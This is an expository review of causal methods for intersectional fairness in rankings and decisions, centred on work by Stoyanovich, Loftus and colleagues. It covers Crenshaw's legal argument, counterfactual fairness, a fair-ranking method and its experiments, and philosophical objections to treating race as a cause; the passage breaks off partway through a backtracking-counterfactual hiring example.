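# Julia Stoyanovich and Joshua Loftus on causal approaches to intersectional fairness

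## The problem of overlapping disadvantage and the causal tools used on it

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether automated decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place, treat social groups unfairly, and what to do if they do. Much of the early work compared groups along one attribute at a time, such as women with men or Black applicants with White ones. Intersectional fairness deals with people who share a combination of attributes. Black women are the standard example of an intersectional group, since their treatment can differ both from that of women in general and from that of Black people in general. A causal approach adds a model of how race, gender and other factors affect the outcome.

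Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, and Joshua Loftus, a statistician at the London School of Economics, have written four papers in this area, one with Ke Yang and three with Lucius Bynum, who were both at New York University in 2021. *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021), presented at FORC, a symposium on responsible computing, gives a way to rank candidates fairly across intersectional groups. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021), presented at the EAAMO conference on equity and access, is about real-world measures that shrink an existing gap. The same three wrote *Counterfactuals for the Future* (AAAI 2023), about predicting what will happen to the same people after an intervention, and an IJCAI 2024 paper on backtracking counterfactuals, which trace a different outcome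 to different starting conditions while keeping every causal mechanism the same.

### Crenshaw's argument

The term intersectionality comes from legal scholarship. Kimberlé Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) examined how American courts handled discrimination suits by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), five Black women argued that the company's seniority system perpetuated past discrimination. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid people off by seniority. The court ruled that the plaintiffs could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and suggested joining it to another suit.

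The plaintiff in *Moore v Hughes Helicopter* had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so the court would not let her represent all women and confined her to statistics about Black women. Black women held between 0 and 2.2 percent of the first-level supervisory jobs in the years at issue. Promoting two Black women would have brought the group up to its expected share, and the court declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. The same difficulty can arise when a dataset is split by intersectional group, because the groups of most concern may have very few people in them.

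Crenshaw concluded from these cases that a Black woman may suffer discrimination much as white women do, much as Black men do, in both ways at once, or in a way particular to Black women. She compared this to a traffic intersection, where a car from any direction, or several cars together, can cause an injury. She wrote that the combined experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

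Crenshaw also criticized the way courts tested for discrimination, and this criticism bears more directly on causal methods. Courts tended to ask whether the plaintiff would have fared better "but for" her race, or "but for" her sex. Crenshaw compared the result to a crowded basement where generally only people with a single disadvantage can climb out through a hatch in the ceiling. A counterfactual is also a but-for test. A method that changes race and gender together answers only part of her criticism, because she also objected to defining discrimination as interference with an otherwise neutral process, when the conditions people live in might themselves need to change.

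### What single-attribute checks miss

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to rankings. A list can represent each gender and each race in proportion and still include too few Black women. Suppose there are 100 candidates, with 25 each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and the top 20 is 10 White women and 10 Black men. The selection rate below is a group's share of the top 20 divided by its share of all candidates, so 1 means proportional representation.

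| Group | Candidates | Places in top 20 | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| All Black candidates | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| White women | 25 | 10 | 2 |
| Black men | 25 | 10 | 2 |
| Black women | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| White men | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Half the list is female and half is Black, and there are no Black women on it. The two checks leave one number free. If *b* Black women make the list, the checks force it to hold 10 − *b* White women, 10 − *b* Black men and *b* White men, and every value of *b* from 0 to 10 passes. Only *b* = 5 is proportional for all four groups. (White men vanish from this list as well. The example shows that the checks are blind, and leaves open which group usually loses.)

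Quotas, a seemingly natural remedy, can exclude the highest-scoring members of some groups while selecting those of others. In *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019) give an example in which 12 applicants compete for four committee seats, and the committee must include two men, two women and at least one person from each of three racial groups. The highest-scoring committee that meets these quotas has a total score of 373 and consists of two White men (99 and 98), a Black woman (90) and an Asian woman (86). It excludes the two highest-scoring women (96 and 95) and two Black men with 91, while the White candidates and men it includes are the highest-scoring in their groups. A committee with scores of 99, 96, 91 and 86 scores only one point less in total and includes the top man, the top woman, the top White candidate and a top-scoring Black candidate.

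Someone who is both Black and female counts toward two quotas but takes only one seat, which frees a seat for a high scorer from a group that doesn't need a quota. The same pattern appeared in survey data on 5,110 people's use of medical care, where selection most disadvantaged the highest-scoring members of the young and American Indian groups. The remedy was to add constraints that spread the exclusion of high scorers more evenly across groups. For a top 20 drawn from that survey, the quotas alone reduced the total score by 28 percent, and the added constraints reduced it by another 3 to 5 percent, depending on the measure. This method takes the scores as given. The paper acknowledges that low scores may reflect historical disadvantage but does not model how that happens.

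Social scientists had complained that it was hard to get testable predictions out of the literature on intersectionality. In *Causally interpreting intersectionality theory*, Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016) proposed reading some of that literature's characteristic claims as claims about cause and effect, and drawing them as causal graphs that researchers can check against data.

"Greater than the sum" can be read arithmetically. If White men average 0 on some scale, Black men −2, White women −3 and Black women −8, separate penalties for race and gender account for 5 of the 8 points, and the combination of the two accounts for the other 3. Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction, and Yang and colleagues include one in their equations. It probably captures less than Crenshaw meant, because a harm that only Black women suffer may not be measurable on the same scale as other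 harms.

### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

A structural causal model has two parts. One is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never loop back. The other is a set of equations, one for each variable, which give its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything unmeasured that affects the variable. (The papers also call it an exogenous variable.)

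Take a moving company that hires partly on weight-lifting ability, an example from the ranking paper. Gender affects lifting ability, and lifting ability affects the hiring score, so lifting ability is a mediator: a variable through which a sensitive attribute affects the outcome. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use an equation small enough to serve for the first link:

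$$X = A + U$$

Let *A* be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, let *X* be the lifting score, and let *U* be the noise term, which covers training, build and anything else that affects the score. Suppose a woman scores 3 and we want to know what she would have scored as a man.

1. Infer the noise term. Since 3 = 0 + *U*, her *U* is 3.
2. Change the variable. Set *A* to 1.
3. Recompute. Her lifting score becomes 1 + 3 = 4, and the hiring score, which depends on it, changes too.

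The result is an interventional counterfactual. It is about her rather than an average man because the calculation keeps her own *U*. In richer models, the data may not determine *U* exactly, so the first step gives a probability distribution over its possible values.

These answers are only as reliable as the equations. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 paper that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not in general identify the right one. They advise treating any equations that survive testing as conjecture, open to revision.

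### Counterfactual fairness

The 2017 definition applies this machinery to a prediction, written *Ŷ*. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for any person with attribute *a* and other observed features *x*,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible prediction *y* and every other value *a′* of the attribute. The subscript on *Ŷ* gives the value that the attribute takes when the model computes the prediction. The left side describes the world as it is. The right side describes the same person, with the same evidence about the noise terms, after the three steps have changed the attribute to *a′*. Fairness requires the two to match.

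Under the original definition, anything the attribute causes can change along with it, as the lifting score did above. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, paraphrases the definition with "all other attributes" held constant, which is an easy misreading. Deleting gender from the inputs is not enough to satisfy the definition, because a predictor that uses only *X* would still treat our applicant as a 3 in the actual world and as a 4 in the counterfactual one.

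A predictor that uses only *U* does satisfy the definition, but some people will dislike the result. Suppose a man and a woman both have a lifting score of 3, but his *U* is 2 and hers is 3. A predictor that rewards *U* rates her higher, although their visible records are the same. Whether a moving company should do this depends on whether lifting ability is a legitimate basis for hiring, and that question can't be answered mathematically.

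Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on records of 21,790 American law students by predicting their first-year grades. One version predicts each student's college grades and admission-test score from race and sex alone, treats the differences between the actual and predicted values as the student's noise terms, and uses only those terms to predict law-school grades. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every feature, including race and sex, and 0.894 for a model that dropped only race and sex.

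That model adds the effect of race to the effect of sex, with no interaction. An additive regression fitted to the made-up averages above, with four groups of equal size, predicts −7.25 for Black women, whose actual average is −8. The 0.75 shortfall goes into their noise terms as if it were particular to each woman, and a predictor built on those terms would count it against her. The definition doesn't require an additive model, since *A* can stand for race and gender together and the equations can include an interaction.

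Researchers also dispute whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity, the much simpler rule that predictions should have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), who had helped to write the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that parity concerns groups while counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. For any predictor that satisfies parity, an opponent can find a causal model that fits the data and under which the predictor is counterfactually unfair. The reply is logically valid, but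 it also shows how heavily a finding of counterfactual fairness depends on the choice of causal model, because the data alone cannot rule out the opponent's model.

### Pre-existing bias

The reason for making such assumptions starts with the source of the unfairness. In their lecture slides *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality + Counterfactuals for the Future*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2023) divide bias into three types, a division they credit to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. Technical bias comes from the technical properties of a system, emergent bias comes from the way people use it, and pre-existing bias comes from society and would exist without any algorithm.

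A policing example from Kusner and colleagues shows why unfairness can be hard to detect by inspecting predictions. A city wants to use arrest records to estimate crime rates by neighborhood. Housing is segregated by race, and police make more arrests in the neighborhoods they patrol more heavily. A common fairness test, equality of opportunity, compares how often the algorithm correctly flags people with a positive label in each group. Because the label here is an arrest, the algorithm can pass the test and still reproduce the pattern of patrols. Detecting the problem requires some account of how the arrests came about.

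Bynum and colleagues start from an existing inequality, such as a gap in access to college entrance exams, and ask which action would narrow it. If a shortage of calculus teachers is one reason for the gap, funding more teachers is one possible action, and a causal model can be used to predict its effect on each group. They concede that it may not be possible in practice to know the mechanisms behind the inequality fully, but they expect an intervention to work better the more it disrupts the actual mechanisms.

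A skeptic could say that this proves less than it seems to, because counting a gap or closing it by quota takes no causal model. A model is needed for narrower questions, such as how much of a difference in scores to undo and what a given intervention will achieve. On the first question, Yang and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that the world is already less unfair, or that corrections should be minimal. That is a moral position, and it doesn't establish which causal diagram is correct. Their own diagram treats race and gender as causes of a person's score. Critics dispute that step, and the work on interventions was designed to avoid it.

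## Ranking people fairly across intersecting groups

Yang and colleagues estimate how race and gender affect a person's score and then remove that effect. They rank all candidates in one list, using the score each would have had as a member of a single chosen group, such as Black women.

### The method

The user starts by naming the sensitive attributes and drawing a causal diagram, which the method does not learn from data. In the moving-company example, the company ranks applicants on a qualification score *Y*. Arrows from gender *G* and race *R* to *Y* represent direct discrimination. Gender and race can also affect *Y* through lifting ability *X*.

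Next, the user decides whether each mediator is resolving, meaning that it is a legitimate basis for decisions and group differences passing through it should stay. Under US labor law, the company may be able to defend a lifting test as a business necessity. A mediator can be resolving for one attribute but not another. An employer might accept a gender difference in lifting ability but want to undo a racial difference that came from unequal access to training. These separate decisions distinguish the method from relabeling two genders and two races as four categories, though Yang and colleagues concede that the two can look alike in the simplest cases.

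The third step is to estimate an equation for each variable that the sensitive attributes affect. For the score it is

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \eta_G G + \eta_R R + \eta_{RG}\,RG + \epsilon^Y$$

Let *G* be 1 for women and *R* be 1 for Black applicants. η<sub>G</sub> and η<sub>R</sub> are the separate effects of being a woman and of being Black. The interaction η<sub>RG</sub> applies only to Black women, because the product *RG* is 0 for everyone else. The last term, ε<sup>Y</sup>, is the person's noise. A similar equation, without *X* and with its own noise term ε<sup>X</sup>, gives lifting ability.

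The method then recomputes every score using the race and gender of one baseline group, keeping each person's noise terms. If lifting is a resolving variable, the method uses the person's actual lifting score. Otherwise, it recomputes the lifting score first and uses that. Finally, it sorts the candidates by their new scores.

### A worked example

Yang and colleagues generated data for the moving company with a weight of 1 from gender to lifting, 0.8 from lifting to the score, 0.12 from gender to the score and 0.08 from race to the score. Race has no effect on lifting. With disadvantage lowering scores, the equations are

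$$X = -G + \epsilon^X, \qquad Y = 0.8X - 0.12G - 0.08R + \epsilon^Y$$

Two invented applicants are a Black woman, with a lifting score of −0.5 and a qualification score of −0.60, and a White man, with a lifting score of 0.2 and a qualification score of 0.16. Zero is near the middle of the scale, so a negative score is just a low one. Her ε<sup>X</sup> is 0.5 and his is 0.2, so she is further above the average for women than he is above the average for men. Both have an ε<sup>Y</sup> of 0.

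With Black women as the baseline, her score does not change. If lifting is treated as resolving, his qualification score becomes 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.12 − 0.08 = −0.04. If it is not, his lifting score first drops to 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and his qualification score becomes 0.8 × (−0.8) − 0.20 = −0.84.

| Ranking | Black woman | White man | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.60 | 0.16 | White man |
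| Corrected, lifting resolving | −0.60 | −0.04 | White man |
| Corrected, lifting non-resolving | −0.60 | −0.84 | Black woman |

Because these equations are linear, the correction is a fixed number of points for each group. Every White man loses 0.20 points if lifting is resolving and 1.00 if it is not. Every Black man loses 0.12 or 0.92, respectively, and every White woman loses 0.08 either way. If lifting is not resolving and both equations include the interaction, the method ranks people by how far their scores are above or below their intersectional group's average.

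Yang and colleagues use the disadvantaged group as the baseline but call the choice "essentially arbitrary". Any other fixed group, or an average over all groups, would also satisfy their definition of fairness. With White men as the baseline, the woman's score rises to −0.40 or 0.40 while the man's stays at 0.16, so the order does not change. In equations like these, changing the baseline adds the same amount to everyone's score, provided that lifting has the same status for race and gender. A new baseline could change the order if, say, an extra unit of lifting ability raised men's scores more than women's.

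### The definition and the proof

The definition of a fair ranking applies counterfactual fairness to ranks instead of predictions. For every rank *k* and every pair of attribute values *a* and *a′*, it requires

$$\Pr(\hat{\tau}(Y_{A\leftarrow a}) = k \mid X=x, A=a) = \Pr(\hat{\tau}(Y_{A\leftarrow a'}) = k \mid X=x, A=a)$$

Here *τ̂* turns scores into ranks, and the arrow marks the race and gender used to compute the score. The calculation leaves resolving mediators at their actual values.

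The proof is short. Write *f<sub>X</sub>* and *f<sub>Y</sub>* for the two equations without their noise terms, and *g₀* and *r₀* for the baseline gender and race. If lifting is non-resolving, a person's corrected score is

$$f_Y\big(f_X(g_0, r_0) + \epsilon^X,\; g_0,\; r_0\big) + \epsilon^Y$$

The person's own race and gender do not appear in this expression, because the method replaces them with the baseline values. The model also assumes that the noise terms do not depend on them. Changing them therefore does not change the distribution of the score or the chance of each rank. If lifting is resolving, the expression also includes the person's actual lifting score, but the definition holds that score fixed.

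The proof assumes that the model is correct and that the data are enough to determine its equations. In particular, it assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both lifting ability and the qualification score. Previous warehouse work could violate this assumption, since it builds strength and may also impress a recruiter. In practice, the equations have to be estimated, so the guarantee is only approximate.

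### The experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 synthetic moving-company applicants, repeating the simulation 100 times. They also tested it on 4,162 arrest records from COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In this test, a low score puts a defendant near the top of a list for release or supportive services, and the number of prior arrests is the mediator.

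| Group | Moving-company applicants | Original top 50 to 200 | COMPAS defendants | Original top 500 to 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 62–64% | 25% | 33–38% |
| Black men | 23% | 27–28% | 59% | 46–49% |
| White women | 23% | 6% | 6% | 7–8% |
| Black women | 14% | 3–9% | 10% | 8–10% |

For the moving company, they treated lifting ability as resolving, meaning that differences in it count as legitimate. The correction gave Black men a selection rate of 1.5, or about 35 percent of the places, and White men a rate just over 1, or a little over 40 percent. A gender gap remained, as it should under that assumption. The total original score of the selected applicants fell by at most 1 percent.

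In the COMPAS data, treating prior arrests as resolving raised the selection rates of Black men and women, sharply reduced that of White men, and lowered the total score by 3 to 8 percent. Treating arrests as non-resolving lowered the total score by 3 to 10 percent and brought all four groups close to proportional representation in the longer lists, but the top 500 contained only Black defendants.

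A variant with 10,000 applicants added age, which lowered lifting ability and scores starting at about 45. A racial quota equalized selection by race but left older applicants at a disadvantage. The causal correction made age nearly irrelevant and didn't require a cutoff for who counted as old.

Many ranking systems learn from past lists instead of sorting on a known score. Yang and colleagues therefore trained ListNet, a standard learning-to-rank algorithm, on corrected moving-company data. They measured average precision, which is high when the people who belong at the top of the list appear there.

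| Training data | Unmodified test data | Corrected test data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | not applicable |
| Corrected, lifting resolving | 68% | 83% |
| Corrected, lifting non-resolving | 27% | 91% |

The correction also changes the test scores, so the 91 percent and 77 percent figures probably measure agreement with different lists. The higher figure doesn't mean that the fairer system predicts the original scores better. The 27 percent matters more in practice, because correcting new applicants' data requires knowing their race and gender, which an employer may not be allowed to use.

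### Problems in the results

The synthetic weights contain no interaction between gender and race. A Black woman's direct penalty is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, the sum of the penalties for gender and race, so the moving-company experiments don't test the more-than-additive harm the extra term is meant to capture. The COMPAS equations can include an interaction, but the paper does not report its size.

The closest thing to a test is in an earlier, longer version of the paper, *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (2020). Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich used 15,675 records from a survey of medical care to fit a separate age curve for each of the four groups. Black women had the lowest selection rate in the original ranking. The correction raised their rate substantially but lowered the total score by 13.6 to 18.8 percent.

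The selection rates for men are harder to accept. Race does not affect lifting ability in the synthetic data, and the method removes the direct effect of race on the score, so Black and White men should have nearly equal rates. Yet the reported rates are 1.5 and just over 1. The 2020 version gives the same figures, and neither version explains the gap. Chance is an unlikely cause after 100 runs. An overcorrection would produce this pattern, but neither mentions one.

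Two other details are inconsistent. For what looks like the same moving-company dataset, the 2020 version reports a loss in total score of 3 to 4 percent instead of at most 1 percent. It also states that the method does not reorder people within a group, as a fixed adjustment per group implies. But it reports ratios of 0.88 to 0.99 between the lowest score selected from a group and the highest score left out, and a ratio below 1 means that someone with a lower score was selected over someone with a higher one. Perhaps the code did not apply the published equations exactly, which might also explain the men's rates.

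The all-Black top 500 in COMPAS probably has a simpler cause, which is that scores can't go below 1. Since 31 percent of the defendants are White, a proportional top 500 would include about 155 of them. But suppose Black men average 6 and White men average 4. A Black man with a score of 1 is 5 points below his group's average, and one with a score of 2 is 4 points below. A White man can be at most 3 points below his, so every Black man with a 1 or a 2 ranks ahead of every White man. The proof assumes that noise terms have the same distribution in every group, and scores with a floor and different group averages can't meet that assumption exactly. In the 2020 version's results, the top 500 includes no White men even when prior arrests are treated as resolving.

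### Untestable assumptions and the burden of proof

Yang and colleagues accept that their causal assumptions are strong and generally untestable, though evidence can refute them in specific cases. They argue in reply that any technical approach to intersectional fairness needs assumptions at least as strong. They also put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to correct less, for example by treating a mediator as resolving.

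On that view, the moving company should have to show that lifting ability matters for the job, which seems right, since the company is in the best position to know. But correcting by default has drawbacks too. If the model puts the gender gap in lifting ability at 1 when it is really 0.5, the non-resolving correction takes 0.4 points too many from every man. A burden of proof can help answer the moral question of who should bear the harm from such errors, but it provides no evidence about the size of the gap, which is an empirical question.

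In *Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism*, Loftus (2024) defends causal models more generally. Loftus argues that researchers should judge a model by its usefulness for a purpose, and that critics should check whether their objection applies equally to a predictive model with the same variables. Causal models can fail in more ways than predictive ones, which Loftus considers a strength. An experiment that changes *X* without changing *Y* refutes the claim that *X* causes *Y*, but not a model that only predicts *Y* from *X*. Loftus adds that researchers should be cautious about assumptions no experiment can test, and should include that warning with any conclusion that depends on them.

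This is a good answer to a reviewer who would accept a regression but reject the same regression with a causal diagram added. It is less reassuring about a hiring list, because the list's usefulness depends on putting the right people at the top, which in turn depends on counterfactual scores that nobody can observe. But a company could test parts of the model by having assessors score the same applications with and without names, which would provide evidence on the direct penalties of 0.12 and 0.08.

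Another response is to report a range. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) derive bounds on counterfactual fairness measures when the data and background knowledge cannot determine a single value. A ranking could list two candidates as tied when their order changes within such a range.

### Is it just demographic parity?

If counterfactual fairness amounts to equal outcomes across groups, as Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argue, the causal model may be unnecessary. Kusner and colleagues had already called their definition a counterfactual analog of demographic parity and listed conditions under which it implies parity. Whether parity also implies counterfactual fairness is disputed. To argue that it does, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity, declare its output to be the person's noise term,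 and use that same output as the prediction, so changing the person's race or gender doesn't change the prediction.

Silva objects that calling a number a cause does not make it one. Nobody can observe both a woman's actual lifting score and the score she would have had as a man, so no experiment can show how closely the two are correlated across people. If they are perfectly correlated, a woman in the top tenth of women would also have been in the top tenth of men, and a predictor based on her standing among women is counterfactually fair. If they aren't, she might have ranked only average among men, and the same predictor would have treated her differently. Parity therefore yields counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions.

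The ranking method, however, makes those strong assumptions. It gives each person one noise term per equation, which stays the same whatever group the model assigns them to. In the non-resolving case, the method ranks people by how far they score above or below their group's average, which produces parity whenever scores are spread in the same way in every group. A simple parity benchmark in Rosenblatt and Witter's paper uses almost the same calculation but also adjusts for differences in spread. For a fully non-resolving ranking, then, the causal model gives a reason for the correction but changes almost nothing in the calculation.

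It does matter when some mediators are resolving. The corrected moving-company ranking leaves women with fewer places by design, and Silva notes that counterfactual fairness has no trivial connection to parity when only some causal paths are blocked.

Rosenblatt and Witter also ran the 2017 law-school method, which uses residuals as noise terms, as the ranking method does. Its predictions clearly failed parity across the four race-gender groups (*p* ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵), although their typical error (0.908) was slightly lower than that of the two simple benchmarks (0.919 and 0.921). Silva attributes such failures to misspecified causal models, and a missing interaction may be part of the reason here.

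### Tests in recruitment and later uses

Rus, de Rijke and Yates (2023), a separate team at the University of Amsterdam, tried the method on hiring in *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment*. They ranked people in 28 occupations using biographies from the web. They scored each person by how closely the biography matched the job title, using word associations known to carry stereotypes. They inferred nationality from names and formed four groups by combining gender with two nationality categories, one European and the other African, Asian and Latin American.

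A single causal model for all occupations failed because women dominate some occupations and men dominate others, so the estimated effects largely canceled out. Among software engineers, European men rose from 34 to 40 percent of the top ten, while African, Asian and Latin American women stayed at zero. Using a separate model for each occupation returned European men to 34 percent and raised those women to 6 percent. But with separate models, the same group of women fell from 6 percent to 2 among accountants.

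Rus and colleagues also trained a ranking model on corrected data and ran it on unmodified biographies, since European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive attributes. At least one group's representation improved in 11 of the 28 occupations, but the balance got worse in others. Accuracy on the top ten was 57 percent on corrected data and 48 percent on the originals, though here too the correction probably changed the target. The scores came from text similarity, not from recruiters, so the study is better evidence of how the method behaves than of bias in hiring.

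The method has since become a standard point of comparison. Rus, de Rijke and Yates (2024) compared it with two other ways of correcting data before ranking in *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, and noted that it was the only one of the three that needs sensitive information about new candidates. The FairDiverse software toolkit includes an implementation. *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (2025) surveys the wider field and finds that most fair-ranking methods still handle only one attribute at a time.

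Recent hiring audits mostly avoid causal models. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) describes a test that adds one demographic signal to a CV, such as a name, and changes nothing else. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) neutralizes information that stands in for a protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes, which requires only query access to the system. Such audits are much easier to run and can detect direct discrimination by the software. But a test that keeps the rest of the CV fixed in effect treats all of it as a resolving mediator. If earlier discrimination kept an applicant from getting a promotion or a degree, the audit treats the resulting gap in the CV as legitimate.

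## Representing race and gender in a causal model

The ranking method needs the score each person would have had with a different race or gender. Critics doubt that such a score exists even in principle, because it is unclear what changing someone's race would involve. It could mean changing their skin color, name or childhood, and each change might produce a different score.

### Objections to treating race as a cause

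In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016), the political scientists Sen and Wasow responded to three problems with studying race as a cause. First, researchers can't assign race in an experiment. Second, nearly everything about a person, including schooling and income, comes after race, so comparing people with equal schooling may remove part of the effect under study. Third, the meaning of race varies between places and periods.

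Their remedy is to split race into elements, such as skin tone and names, and study one at a time. A researcher can vary a racial cue, such as the name on an application, or compare members of one racial group who differ in a single element. Names can be strong cues. According to lecture slides also called *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025), about 90 percent of people with the surname Washington are Black and 98 percent of those named Yoder are White. But a study of names measures the effect of names, which may be only part of the effect of race.

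Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that many supposed effects of a category are part of what defines it. For example, belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what Catholicism is, not a cause or effect of being Catholic. They call this a constitutive relation. A cause comes before its effect, but constitutive features define a category all at once.

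This conflicts with modularity, the assumption behind interventional counterfactuals that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants got in. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. In the usual causal diagram, sex affects the choice of department, and both affect admission. To isolate direct discrimination, an analyst can imagine sending everyone to the math department and then changing only the sex on the application form.

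Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that men's greater tendency to apply to math is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. If everyone applied to math, that meaning would change, and the admissions committee might treat women differently. The calculation assumes that the committee would treat them the same. They add that such patterns are what make sex discrimination a special kind of wrong. A committee that disliked attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it wouldn't commit the same kind of wrong, because earlobes have no comparable social meaning.

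They concede that one feature can change for one person, as when an employer considers a Catholic who never attends Mass. This concession seems to help counterfactual fairness, which is about one person at a time, but the method's equations come from data on whole groups, so the estimated effect of race still reflects what race means across society.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, give the example of Nora, a Latina woman with an income of $40,000 who is denied a loan. Whether she would have got the loan if she were not Latina depends on which other facts about her stay the same, and they argue that there is no neutral way to choose those facts. Counterfactual fairness lets her income change along with her race, but someone still has to decide which facts depend on race.

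They also argue that the method depends on a discredited theory of race. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a position in a social hierarchy, it arguably can't be changed without changing that hierarchy. That leaves race as a biological trait, a view they consider scientifically outdated. The step about social hierarchy is the weakest, and later work challenges it.

### A reply using two levels of description

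Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, argue that race can be a cause even though it is socially constructed. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson object. The object's being red causes the pecking, even though nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade. "Red" and "crimson" belong in two models, one a simplified version of the other, rather than in one model as separate causes.

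Race can be treated as a summary of lower-level facts such as appearance, ancestry, name and social position. Changing a person's race then means changing enough of those facts to put the person in another racial category. Someone who sees race as socially constructed can therefore describe the change coherently.

The simplification works only if every way of making the change has about the same effect on the outcome. This condition is plausible for the bird but hard to meet for race. An employer might react strongly to an applicant's name but hardly at all to the applicant's neighborhood, in which case there is no single effect of race to report. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still requires moral judgments about which comparison matters.

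In *Causal Agnosticism about Race*, Tolbert (2024) recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes often don't hold for race. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extend their critique to studies that replace race with perceived race.

### Three responses from Stoyanovich and Loftus

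Stoyanovich, Loftus and their co-authors have tried three approaches.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender as causes (ranking, 2021) | Race can change in the model while the other mechanisms stay the same | A realistic account of what race is |
| Categories as partitions (interventions, 2021) | People can be sorted into groups | Any estimate of how much race or gender contributes to a gap |
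| Race held fixed (backtracking, 2024) | Someone can specify what each person could change | The comparison with the same person in another group |

Yang and colleagues call their model "a simplified and reductive approximation" and recommend an inclusive vetting process before anyone deploys it or claims that it is fair. They also suggest that, under the right conditions, the model can disentangle several "bundles of sticks". But Sen and Wasow proposed changing one stick at a time, while the ranking method changes a person's whole racial category, apart from any mediators it holds fixed. Calling the model an approximation also presupposes that there is a true value to approximate, which the critics dispute. The 2025 account provides such a value, but only where its demanding condition holds.

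In their 2021 paper on interventions, Bynum and colleagues avoid the dispute by treating a social category as a partition, a way of dividing people into groups. They assume only that a category consists of people, who need not share any attribute. Black women, for example, are one group in a division by race and gender. The causal model represents how an intervention, such as new funding, affects each group's outcomes.

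The approach still restricts the diagram, because race and socioeconomic history can't both appear as causal variables if they partly define each other. It also doesn't settle how to define the groups. For example, a survey that records gender as strictly binary can miss a gap affecting non-binary people.

### How backtracking works

A partition is enough to measure a gap and choose a remedy, but it can't show whether a decision was unfair to a particular person. In the 2023 workshop paper *Backtracking Counterfactual Fairness*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich test whether changing a person's predicted outcome would place an undue burden on that person. They presented the full method in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024).

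A backtracking counterfactual starts from a different outcome, such as a job offer, and works back to the starting conditions that could have produced it, instead of changing a person's race and recomputing the outcome. The equations and the person's race stay the same, and only the noise terms can differ.

The user first divides the noise terms into mutable ones, which a person could change, and immutable ones. In the basic version, the immutable terms keep their actual values and the mutable terms take new values drawn at random from the whole population. The user then picks an opportunity set *S*, the changeable factors that represent a person's opportunity to get the outcome.

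With an asterisk marking counterfactual values, a predictor gives a person equality of counterfactual opportunity if, for every possible outcome *y\**,

$$P(S^* \mid \hat{Y}^*=y^*, \hat{Y}=y, X=x, A=a) = P(S^* \mid \hat{Y}^*=y^*)$$

Here *y* is the person's actual outcome, *a* is their group and *x* is their other observed features. The left side describes the ways this person could have received outcome *y\**, and the right side describes the ways people in general could have received it. A group-level version compares one group with another.

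Required effort is the distance between a person's current situation and the situations that would produce the other outcome:

$$L\big(s,\; P(S^* \mid \hat{Y}^*=y^*, \hat{Y}=y, X=x, A=a)\big)$$

The person's actual value of the opportunity set is *s*, and *L* is a cost function that the user chooses.

### A worked hiring rule

Bynum and colleagues illustrate the method with an employer that makes an offer to every applicant who is qualified or in the majority group. Half the applicants are in the majority group. Qualification scores follow a standard normal distribution in both groups, and a score above 0 counts as qualified. The score is mutable and is the only item in the opportunity set.

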